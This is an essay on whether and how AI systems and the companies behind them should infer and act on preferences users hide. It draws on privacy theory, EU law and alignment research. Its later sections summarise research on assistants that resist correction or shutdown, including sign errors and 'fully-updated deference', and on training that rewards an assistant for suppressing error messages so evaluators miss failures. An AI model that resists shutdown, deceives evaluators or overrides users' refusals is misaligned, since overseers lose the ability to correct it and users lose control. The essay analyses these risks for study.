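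Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold some data doesn't by itself give a company permission to hold whatever it can work out from that data, though companies often assume it does. Shoppers may accept that Target has a record of the vitamins they bought and still object to its knowing that they are pregnant. She argues that the norms for an inferred fact should depend on what kind of fact it is, and that companies may have to handle the original data more strictly once it becomes clear how much it reveals. On this view, Adam's agreement to let the company store his conversations didn't cover a file about his vanity.

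Nissenbaum's theory is less helpful for judging how information is used, because its five parameters describe where information goes, not what the recipient does with it. Suppose Adam tells his assistant in confidence that he likes flattery, and the company uses this to sell him a more expensive subscription. The information has not reached anyone new. Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded that the theory needs another parameter to cover use, as her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged. The theory also favours established norms by default, and there are probably none for what an AI assistant may guess about its user. For new practices like this, she suggests directly weighing the interests, values and purposes at stake.

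Wachter and Mittelstadt would regulate inference itself. In their 2019 article, they argue that European data protection law gives people control over how companies collect their data but very little over how companies evaluate them. They propose a right that would cover "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and inferences that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing them on a large scale, a company would have to explain

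- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could afterwards challenge inferences they thought unreasonable. Wachter and Mittelstadt add that users' expectations alone can't justify a practice, since a practice can become common without being desirable.

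An inference that Adam secretly likes flattery could embarrass him, so it might well count as high-risk. The company would then struggle to show that the inference was reliable, because it can't tell from its feedback how many people hide the taste. Taken strictly, the right would stop companies from inferring hidden preferences without outside evidence. Some people would welcome that, but using the right to challenge an inference would still be awkward for Adam, because he would have to argue with the company about the preference he wanted to keep quiet, and its model already discounts his denials.

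### The case against restraint

Some philosophers deny that inference can violate privacy if the evidence is legitimate. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) imagines that Jones tells his neighbour Tim technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and discovers that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. He concludes that Jones probably does too, which Jones didn't want him to know. Mainz argues that Tim has not violated Jones's right to privacy, because each step was legitimate. He adds that if an inference could violate someone's rights, then merely having a thought could too, which many theorists reject.

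This argument is a weaker defence of the company than it seems. It concerns only the right to privacy, so the company might have other reasons not to draw an inference. It also applies only to information obtained legitimately. Mainz allows that a questioner may have obtained answers by deception if they knew what the answers would reveal, and knew that the other person didn't realise this and wouldn't like it. A company that encourages people to chat so that it can learn what they hide is in much the same position.

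A more practical objection is that restraint can fail the people it is meant to protect. Suppose Dana's violent partner reads her messages. She asks her assistant how to copy a passport, which buses run at night and whether a phone records where it has been. She is planning to leave but can't say so. An assistant that infers nothing beyond what she says will answer the three questions and might suggest sending the bus times to her partner.

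Dana needs the assistant to infer that she may be at risk and to act on that in a way that looks ordinary to anyone reading over her shoulder. Replying with the address of a women's shelter could put her in greater danger. The assistant could, for instance, answer the question about phones fully, including how to switch off location sharing. It should also keep no record of its suspicion. A ban on storing and disclosing the inference would protect her, but she would be worse off if the assistant could not make it at all.

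If the assistant never guesses what Adam likes, he loses only some pleasant remarks. The case for not guessing is therefore much stronger for him than for Dana, and no single balance between guessing and holding back would suit them both.

### Hidden desires that may deserve no weight

Neither Adam's taste for flattery nor Dana's wish to escape harms anyone, but people also hide desires that would hurt others if satisfied. The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought that social decisions should depend on people's preferences, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he excluded antisocial ones, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else.

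Robert Goodin's *Laundering Preferences* (1986) distinguishes two ways a society can deal with such desires. It can filter outcomes, as a bill of rights does when it stops a majority from getting certain things, or it can filter preferences before counting them. Goodin defends some filtering of preferences and observes that people do some of it themselves, since they tend to hold back preferences they would be ashamed to defend in public.

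Correcting for concealment could undo that work. Suppose the company asks 1,000 office workers whether they would like their assistant to help them mock colleagues behind their backs. Fifty say yes, but good outside evidence shows 250 would like it. Some of the other 200 may have said no because they thought such a wish shouldn't count. If the company raises its figure to 250 and builds the feature, it has overruled them. If it follows Harsanyi, it will give no weight to any of the 250 wishes, so it had little reason to uncover the hidden 200, except perhaps to protect their colleagues.

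Embarrassment is a poor guide to which desires to exclude, since people hide illness, poverty and unpopular faiths as well as malice. Harsanyi's test depends on the motive behind a desire, and motives are often unclear. A man who wants his assistant to tell him that he is cleverer than his colleague Priya may be envious of her or just vain. His request is the same in both cases, so the company would have to infer his motive and would face the difficulties that the no-free-lunch theorem raises.

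A wish for secrecy may itself deserve no weight. Dana's partner also wants to keep his conduct hidden, but this gives an assistant no reason to help him track her phone. In *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays*, a review of the book in which Nagel reprinted his essay, Gardner says Nagel recognises that people have used appeals to privacy to mask terrible abuses. But Gardner also reports Nagel's view that liberals should leave private attitudes alone and concentrate on how people must treat one another. A company that searched its users' conversations for malicious wishes in order to discount them would be inspecting those private attitudes.

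A company could avoid inferring users' hidden preferences by filtering outcomes. If its assistant refuses to mock colleagues for anyone, the company never has to find out which users would enjoy the mockery.

### How special care can expose people

A company that wants to respect Adam's wish to hide his liking for flattery would first have to infer that he likes it. Adam and a man who truly dislikes flattery both said no when asked if they liked it, so the company could tell them apart only with a model of how people conceal preferences.

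If the company then treats only the suspected hiders with care, it can expose them. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 users secretly like flattery. A detector flags 160 of them, along with 80 of the other 800 users. The company deletes the line about flattery from these 240 people's customer files. An employee who sees that the line is missing can work out that the customer has about a 67% chance (160 in 240) of secretly liking flattery, compared with 20% among all users. The deletion therefore reveals information it was meant to hide, and it does nothing for the 40 hiders the detector missed.

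Government agencies face a similar problem when they refuse to confirm or deny that a secret record exists. The refusal protects the secret only if they give the same answer when no record exists.

### The same rule for everyone

The company can avoid exposing people by deleting the line from every file, so that a missing line reveals nothing about any of them.

One such rule is never to infer anybody's attitude to flattery. Adam's treatment would then depend only on what he says, so nobody could infer his secret from it. The rule is hard to follow because an assistant might respond to something correlated with liking flattery, such as a user writing longer messages after a compliment. To check for this, the company would have to compare the assistant's treatment of people who like flattery with its treatment of people who don't.

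A rule against inferring hidden preferences would also fail Dana, who can't ask for what she needs. Applying the rule to personal safety as well as flattery would be a serious mistake, so someone has to decide where it applies.

The company could instead offer everyone a private setting. Adam could turn on flattery for conversations he has alone, and the company would not need to guess his preference, though it would still have to protect the record of his choice. If only people with something to hide opened the settings page, visiting it would be revealing too, so the company might ask every new user to choose during installation. This would suit Adam, who knows what he likes, but it might not help Ben, who can't admit his taste even to himself, or Dana, whose partner could find the setting.

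Dana would gain more from help that everybody sees. The assistant could end every answer about phones and location with the same short note on how to switch off sharing and where to get confidential advice. Her partner would learn nothing from the note if he knew that everyone who asks such a question gets it. Most users wouldn't need the note, but reading it would take them only a few seconds.

Rules like these still require a concealment model, because the company must believe that enough people hide a wish for flattery, or danger at home, to justify a rule. But this belief is about the population, so a mistake doesn't expose any individual. If hardly anyone needs the note, the company has only wasted some screen space.

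### What European law restricts

European Union law already applies a common rule to inferences about certain subjects. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies and public bodies from processing data that reveal such things as a person's religion, politics, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Processing includes collecting, storing, using and disclosing data, so the article covers most of what the company might do with a hidden preference.

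The leading judgment on inferred information is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). It concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of private interests online. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court ruled out publishing data that named the spouse or partner of someone in charge of a publicly funded organisation. Readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the declarations did not state it.

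As Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* explains, the court held that Article 9 covers any data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" about a person. According to the law firm Wiggin, a narrower reading would have protected some types of sensitive data less than others and been inconsistent with the rest of the regulation.

In a 2023 case about Meta, the court said that the Article 9 prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines counts as health data even though the customer may be buying them for someone else. A company that guesses at hidden preferences therefore can't escape Article 9 by arguing that its guess is only probable or turned out to be wrong.

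A liking for flattery isn't on the GDPR's list of specially protected data, so Adam has only the general protections. But a record that a man prefers flirtatious compliments from male voices could indirectly reveal his sexual orientation, and the stricter rules would then apply. If the company relied on explicit consent, it would have to ask all its users, because asking only the men it suspected of being gay would reveal its suspicion.

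The EU's AI Act restricts some methods of inference. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It also bans systems that infer emotions, including embarrassment and shame, from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer in the EU therefore couldn't scan its employees' faces for signs of embarrassment when they deny liking flattery. The ban wouldn't stop it from looking for embarrassment in the wording of their messages, because the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude emotion recognition from text alone, but the GDPR would still apply.

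Neither law contains the full right that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed. The court moved a little closer to it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. But this right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and an assistant's decision to flatter someone would rarely qualify.

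## How a system can act without knowing how much is hidden

Even where the law lets a company infer who likes flattery, the company may have no idea how many people hide it. Its assistant still has to speak to them in some manner. The company could build an assistant that stays unsure and lets people correct it, or choose a manner that does tolerably well whatever the true figure is. (All figures about flattery in this section are invented.)

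### Assistants that expect correction

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines the assistance game. In this game, the robot can't see the person's values, but both know how likely each possible set of values was at the outset, and each sees what the other does. The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it fetches her coffee but doesn't want any itself.

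The person and the robot both gain when the robot learns what she wants, so she has a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the two items worth most to her are both staples, for a total of 1.02. A robot that starts with every value of θ equally likely, and assumes she is making the items she values most, will respond with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that recognises that she is teaching it will make 50 of each, worth 50.

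The lesson fails if the robot misunderstands why the person made one of each. A woman who likes flattery but denies it hides her preference instead of teaching it, because she is thinking of an audience that the basic game leaves out. Designers could include the embarrassment of saying yes in the reward, since the reward can depend on the person's own actions. But the assistant would then have to know how embarrassing a yes is and for whom, which amounts to a model of concealment.

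*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If she allows exactly those actions that benefit her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her.

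Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that a user likes flattery, which is worth 1 to her if she does and −2 if she doesn't. Flattering her without asking is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average. Asking first is worth 0.7 if she answers honestly. But if users who like flattery refuse it at a hiding rate of h, asking is worth only

0.7(1 − h),

which falls below 0.1 once h exceeds about 86%. An assistant whose designers set the rate at 90% would therefore flatter people without asking. Even if a user refused, it would put the chance that she likes flattery at about 68%, just above the two thirds at which flattery starts to pay.

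Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about an action's worth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

σ²s − |μ|c,

where c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and s measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its worth to her rises. Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive only if s is positive. If people refused a pleasure more firmly the more they wanted it, s would be negative and the robot should never wait.

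The paper also gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch. That is sensible, but by the same calculation, an assistant would ignore an adult whose refusals its designers had wrongly attributed to shame.

### When the model of the person is wrong

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that if every action that is best for a person's real goal is also best for another goal, seeing her act once can't make a robot certain which goal she has, even if she is perfectly rational. For instance, a user who dislikes flattery may have only one best reply when asked about it, "no". A user who likes it but is ashamed may have two equally good replies, "no" and a change of subject, and give each half the time. If the assistant starts with even odds, a "no" raises the chance that she dislikes flattery only to two thirds.

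*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what a person wants from her orders and acts on that conclusion. The second robot does better on average if the person makes mistakes and the robot has the right model of her, because it can disobey a mistaken order.

In simulations, Milli and colleagues then gave the second robot the wrong list of things the person might care about. When the list included irrelevant items, the robot obeyed more often than with the right list and still did better than the obedient robot. When items were missing, it obeyed too rarely and could do worse than the obedient robot. They conclude that designers should prefer a list that is too long to one that is too short.

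An assistant's model could easily omit who else can see the screen. If Adam told the assistant during a meeting to stop complimenting him, it might conclude that he dislikes compliments in every setting, or treat the order as a mistake and compliment him again in front of his colleagues.

A robot that assumes a person holds whatever values make their orders most probable will act the same way even if it misjudges how often the person makes random errors. This result doesn't cover concealment out of embarrassment, which is not a random error.

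Milli and colleagues also propose a test for items missing from the robot's list. The robot obeys the first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks how often it would have chosen to follow each one if it had seen no others. If the list is adequate, it should almost always have chosen to follow them. If it would have done so less often, it keeps obeying. The test improved results when items were missing and worsened them only slightly when none were. Like the consistency tests on raters, it would miss a user who, out of shame, always asks for plain replies.

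*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a simple game to show that a single programming error can make a robot ignore all correction. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the person values. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it count the −50 as +54, so it takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of games. That averages to a loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the 2 she can win at most in any one game.

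An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. The robot treats the person's order as information about what she values, and its formula favours the risky action whatever she values. If Carey requires the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores her, which earns 0.9 on average. But the losses return if the robot can find a route on which the switch doesn't work.

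An assistant would make the equivalent mistake with flattery if it were certain that "no" means "yes" and treated each request to stop as encouragement. Carey argues for safeguards that need fewer things to be right, such as one small piece of code that engineers have checked. The flattery company could add a fixed rule that the assistant always obeys "stop flattering me." Adam would lose some compliments he enjoys, but the assistant could no longer override anyone's refusal because of a wrong hiding rate.

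A further objection to relying on uncertainty applies even to a system without errors. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes it to MIRI, the research organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which was replying to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. An article titled *updated deference* gives the full argument. A system that is unsure of its goal may let people shut it down because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. But it would usually achieve that goal better if it kept watching people, learned all it could and then pursued the goal itself. Once it had finished learning, it would average over any remaining doubt and have no further reason to defer. If it could foresee this, it might resist being shut down even before then.

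This would matter only if the system ended up with the wrong goal. It would then be as hard to correct as a system that had the wrong goal from the start.

Part of this argument about very capable systems also applies to a modest assistant. Feedback alone cannot settle the hiding rate, so an assistant might still be unsure of it after collecting all the feedback it could ever get. That doubt would no longer be a reason to ask, because the assistant would already know that the answers couldn't resolve it. It would average over the possible hiding rates and act, and if the average favoured flattery, further refusals of the same kind wouldn't change its behaviour.

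### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Feedback can mislead a system even when the person giving it hides nothing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. In its examples, an assistant installs software and an evaluator judges the work from a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so the log may not show that an installation failed. Training rewards the assistant for suppressing errors if the evaluator is too trusting, and for producing long logs she would rather not read if she is too suspicious of short ones.

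Lang and colleagues then ask what developers could recover if they knew exactly what the evaluator believes on seeing each log. Her choices depend on the average value of everything she thinks may have happened, so developers who knew her beliefs could infer her values from her choices. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for her beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck.

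Some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of her beliefs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing error messages. Suppose she thinks the two cases are equally likely, and her choices imply that such a log is worth 4 to her. Success could be worth 4 in both cases, 8 without suppression and 0 with it, or 0 without suppression and 8 with it. A system that settled on the last possibility would learn to suppress errors. In general, her feedback can't distinguish two sets of values if the differences between them average to zero under each of her beliefs.

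Lang and colleagues prove that where no such ambiguity exists, a small enough error in the model of her beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Where it does exist, they suggest that systems might act conservatively, or that developers might combine many evaluations that take little effort with a few that take more, done by people who see everything.

Nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a long log. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore models what an evaluator believes about a few features that matter to her. In one example, a reviewer scores pieces of code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a security flaw that she misses, and she sees no other flaws. Her scores then don't show how much she minds flaws, and a system could even conclude that she likes them.

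Adding one piece whose flaw she notices solves the problem, even though she still misses the other flaw. If she gives 5 to a piece she considers valid and free of flaws, and −10 to an otherwise identical piece with a visible flaw, a flaw must be worth −15 to her. This works only if the developers know which flaw she saw and which she missed.

Developers will rarely know a reviewer's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that a more flexible model can stand in for the true one under two conditions. It must be able to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and the feedback must still leave no ambiguity under the more flexible model. They suggest building such models from large AI models, but they haven't tested the idea.

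The reviewer errs because she doesn't know about the flaw. She sincerely reports what she believes, as do the inattentive raters in Xing's work. Developers could show her the flaw and see how her score changed, and she would have no reason to resist. But Adam already knows that he likes flattery, so showing him more of what the assistant did wouldn't make him admit it.

Lang and Forré's result also helps less with concealment. A model that allows any hiding rate is sure to include the true rate, but it leaves the survey answers as ambiguous as before. The company could remove the ambiguity only by restricting the rates the model allows, which might exclude the true one.

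### A default for users who have said nothing

The company also has to decide how its assistant should treat new users. Suppose it has grounds to believe that nobody falsely claims to like flattery and that no more than three quarters of those who like it deny it. The 20% who said yes then imply that the share who like it, p, is between 20% and 80%. As before, flattery is worth 1 to each person who likes it and −2 to each person who doesn't, and a plain manner is worth 0 to everyone. Flattering everyone is worth

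p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

per user, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. That corresponds to a hiding rate of 70%, so the company doesn't need the exact rate, only which side of 70% it is on. If it could show that no more than half of those who like flattery deny it, p would be at most 40%, and it could reject default flattery without learning anything more.

Since p could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, either default could be wrong. The table shows each policy's regret per user, defined here as how far it falls short of the better of the two defaults.

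| Policy | Regret if p is 20% | Regret if p is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Flatter everyone | 1.4 | 0 |
| Flatter nobody | 0 | 0.4 |
| Flatter a random 22% of users | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The last row comes from choosing the share of users to flatter, x, so that the two regrets are equal:

1.4x = 0.4(1 − x).

This gives x = 2/9, or about 22%, and a largest regret of about 0.31. No other share has a smaller one.

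Flattering nobody seems a more sensible default than flattering 22% of users. If p is 20%, the 22% policy would flatter about 222 people in every 1,000, and 178 of them would dislike it. Flattering nobody avoids the risk of leaving users worse off than a plain manner would. If the company can put odds on p, either flattering everyone or flattering nobody will always do at least as well on average as any mixture, and flattering everyone is better only if the company considers high values of p very likely. The mixture suits a company that refuses to give any odds and minds equally about erring in either direction.

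### Letting each user choose in private

A private setting would avoid the choice between defaults. Suppose flattery starts switched off and each user can switch it on. If everyone who likes flattery switches it on and nobody else does, the setting is worth p per user. That is better than flattering everyone or nobody for every p between 20% and 80%, so the company doesn't have to estimate p.

Even if only half of those who like flattery switch the setting on, it does at least as well as either default across the whole range. It is then worth p/2. When p is 20%, that is 0.1, compared with 0 for flattering nobody. When p is 80%, it is 0.4, the same as flattering everyone.

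These figures assume that enough people trust the setting to be private. If users suspect that their employer or the company can see their choice, it becomes another reported preference, and the company has made no progress. People also have to know what they want, and Ben doesn't. Others may turn the setting on out of curiosity and find it annoying, or enjoy it and later wish they had left it off. If p is 20%, 200 people in every 1,000 gain at most 1 each, and the whole benefit disappears if only 100 of the other 800 make this mistake.

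Someone who leaves flattery on reveals less about their taste for it than someone who switches it on, so the company might prefer to have it on by default. But people who dislike flattery and never find the setting would then lose 2 each. Suppose everyone who likes flattery would leave it on, but only half of them would switch it on themselves. When p is 80%, having it on by default is better as long as at least one person who dislikes it switches it off. When p is 20%, it is better only if fewer than one in sixteen of those who dislike it fail to switch it off. The best default therefore depends on p again, unless the company makes every new user choose during installation.

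### When evidence is worth buying

If a private setting isn't possible, or people don't trust it, the company could pay for outside evidence about p. It should do so only if the evidence could change its decision. A study that could only narrow the range from 20–80% to 20–60%, however accurate, would be worth nothing to a company that already flatters nobody.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 25% chance that p is 80% and a 75% chance that it is 20%. It can't get these odds from the survey. Without more evidence, it should flatter nobody. If a study revealed p exactly, there is a 25% chance that the company would change this policy and gain 0.4 points per user. The study is therefore worth 0.1 points per user, or 100 points for 1,000 users and 100,000 points for a million. If the study cost the equivalent of 5,000 points, the company should buy it if it has a million users but not if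 it has 1,000.

Less accurate evidence may be worth nothing. Suppose a study would report "high" 80% of the time when p is 80%, and 10% of the time when p is 20%. A "high" report would raise the company's estimate of the chance that p is 80% from 25% to about 73%. With these two possible values of p, flattering everyone is better than flattering nobody only if that chance is above 78%. The company would flatter nobody whatever the study reported, so it shouldn't pay for the study. If the study reported "high" only 5% of the time when p is 20%, a "high" report would raise the chance to 84%, and the study would be worth about 28 points per 1,000 users.

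If the company can offer a private setting, it would probably do better to spend its money on finding out whether people trust it.

### Who pays for caution

If p is 80%, the regret of 0.4 for flattering nobody is a net figure. Of every 1,000 users, 800 miss something worth 1 to each of them, and 200 avoid a loss of 2 each. If hiding rates match the survey, 600 of the 800 would deny liking flattery if asked. The company can easily serve the 200 who would admit it by flattering anyone who asks, so only the 600 lose from its caution. If p is 20%, nobody is hiding a liking for flattery, so nobody loses from the company's caution as long as those who like flattery ask for it.

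For flattery, I would accept that cost, but the balance is different for Dana, who can't tell her assistant that she is planning to leave a violent partner. In general, doing something for everyone pays if the share of people who need it is above

L / (G + L),

where G is what each of them gains and L is what each of the others loses. For flattery, that share is two thirds. The short note on location sharing and confidential advice might be worth 100 to someone in Dana's position and cost everyone else 0.01. The company should then include the note if more than about one user in 10,000 needs it.
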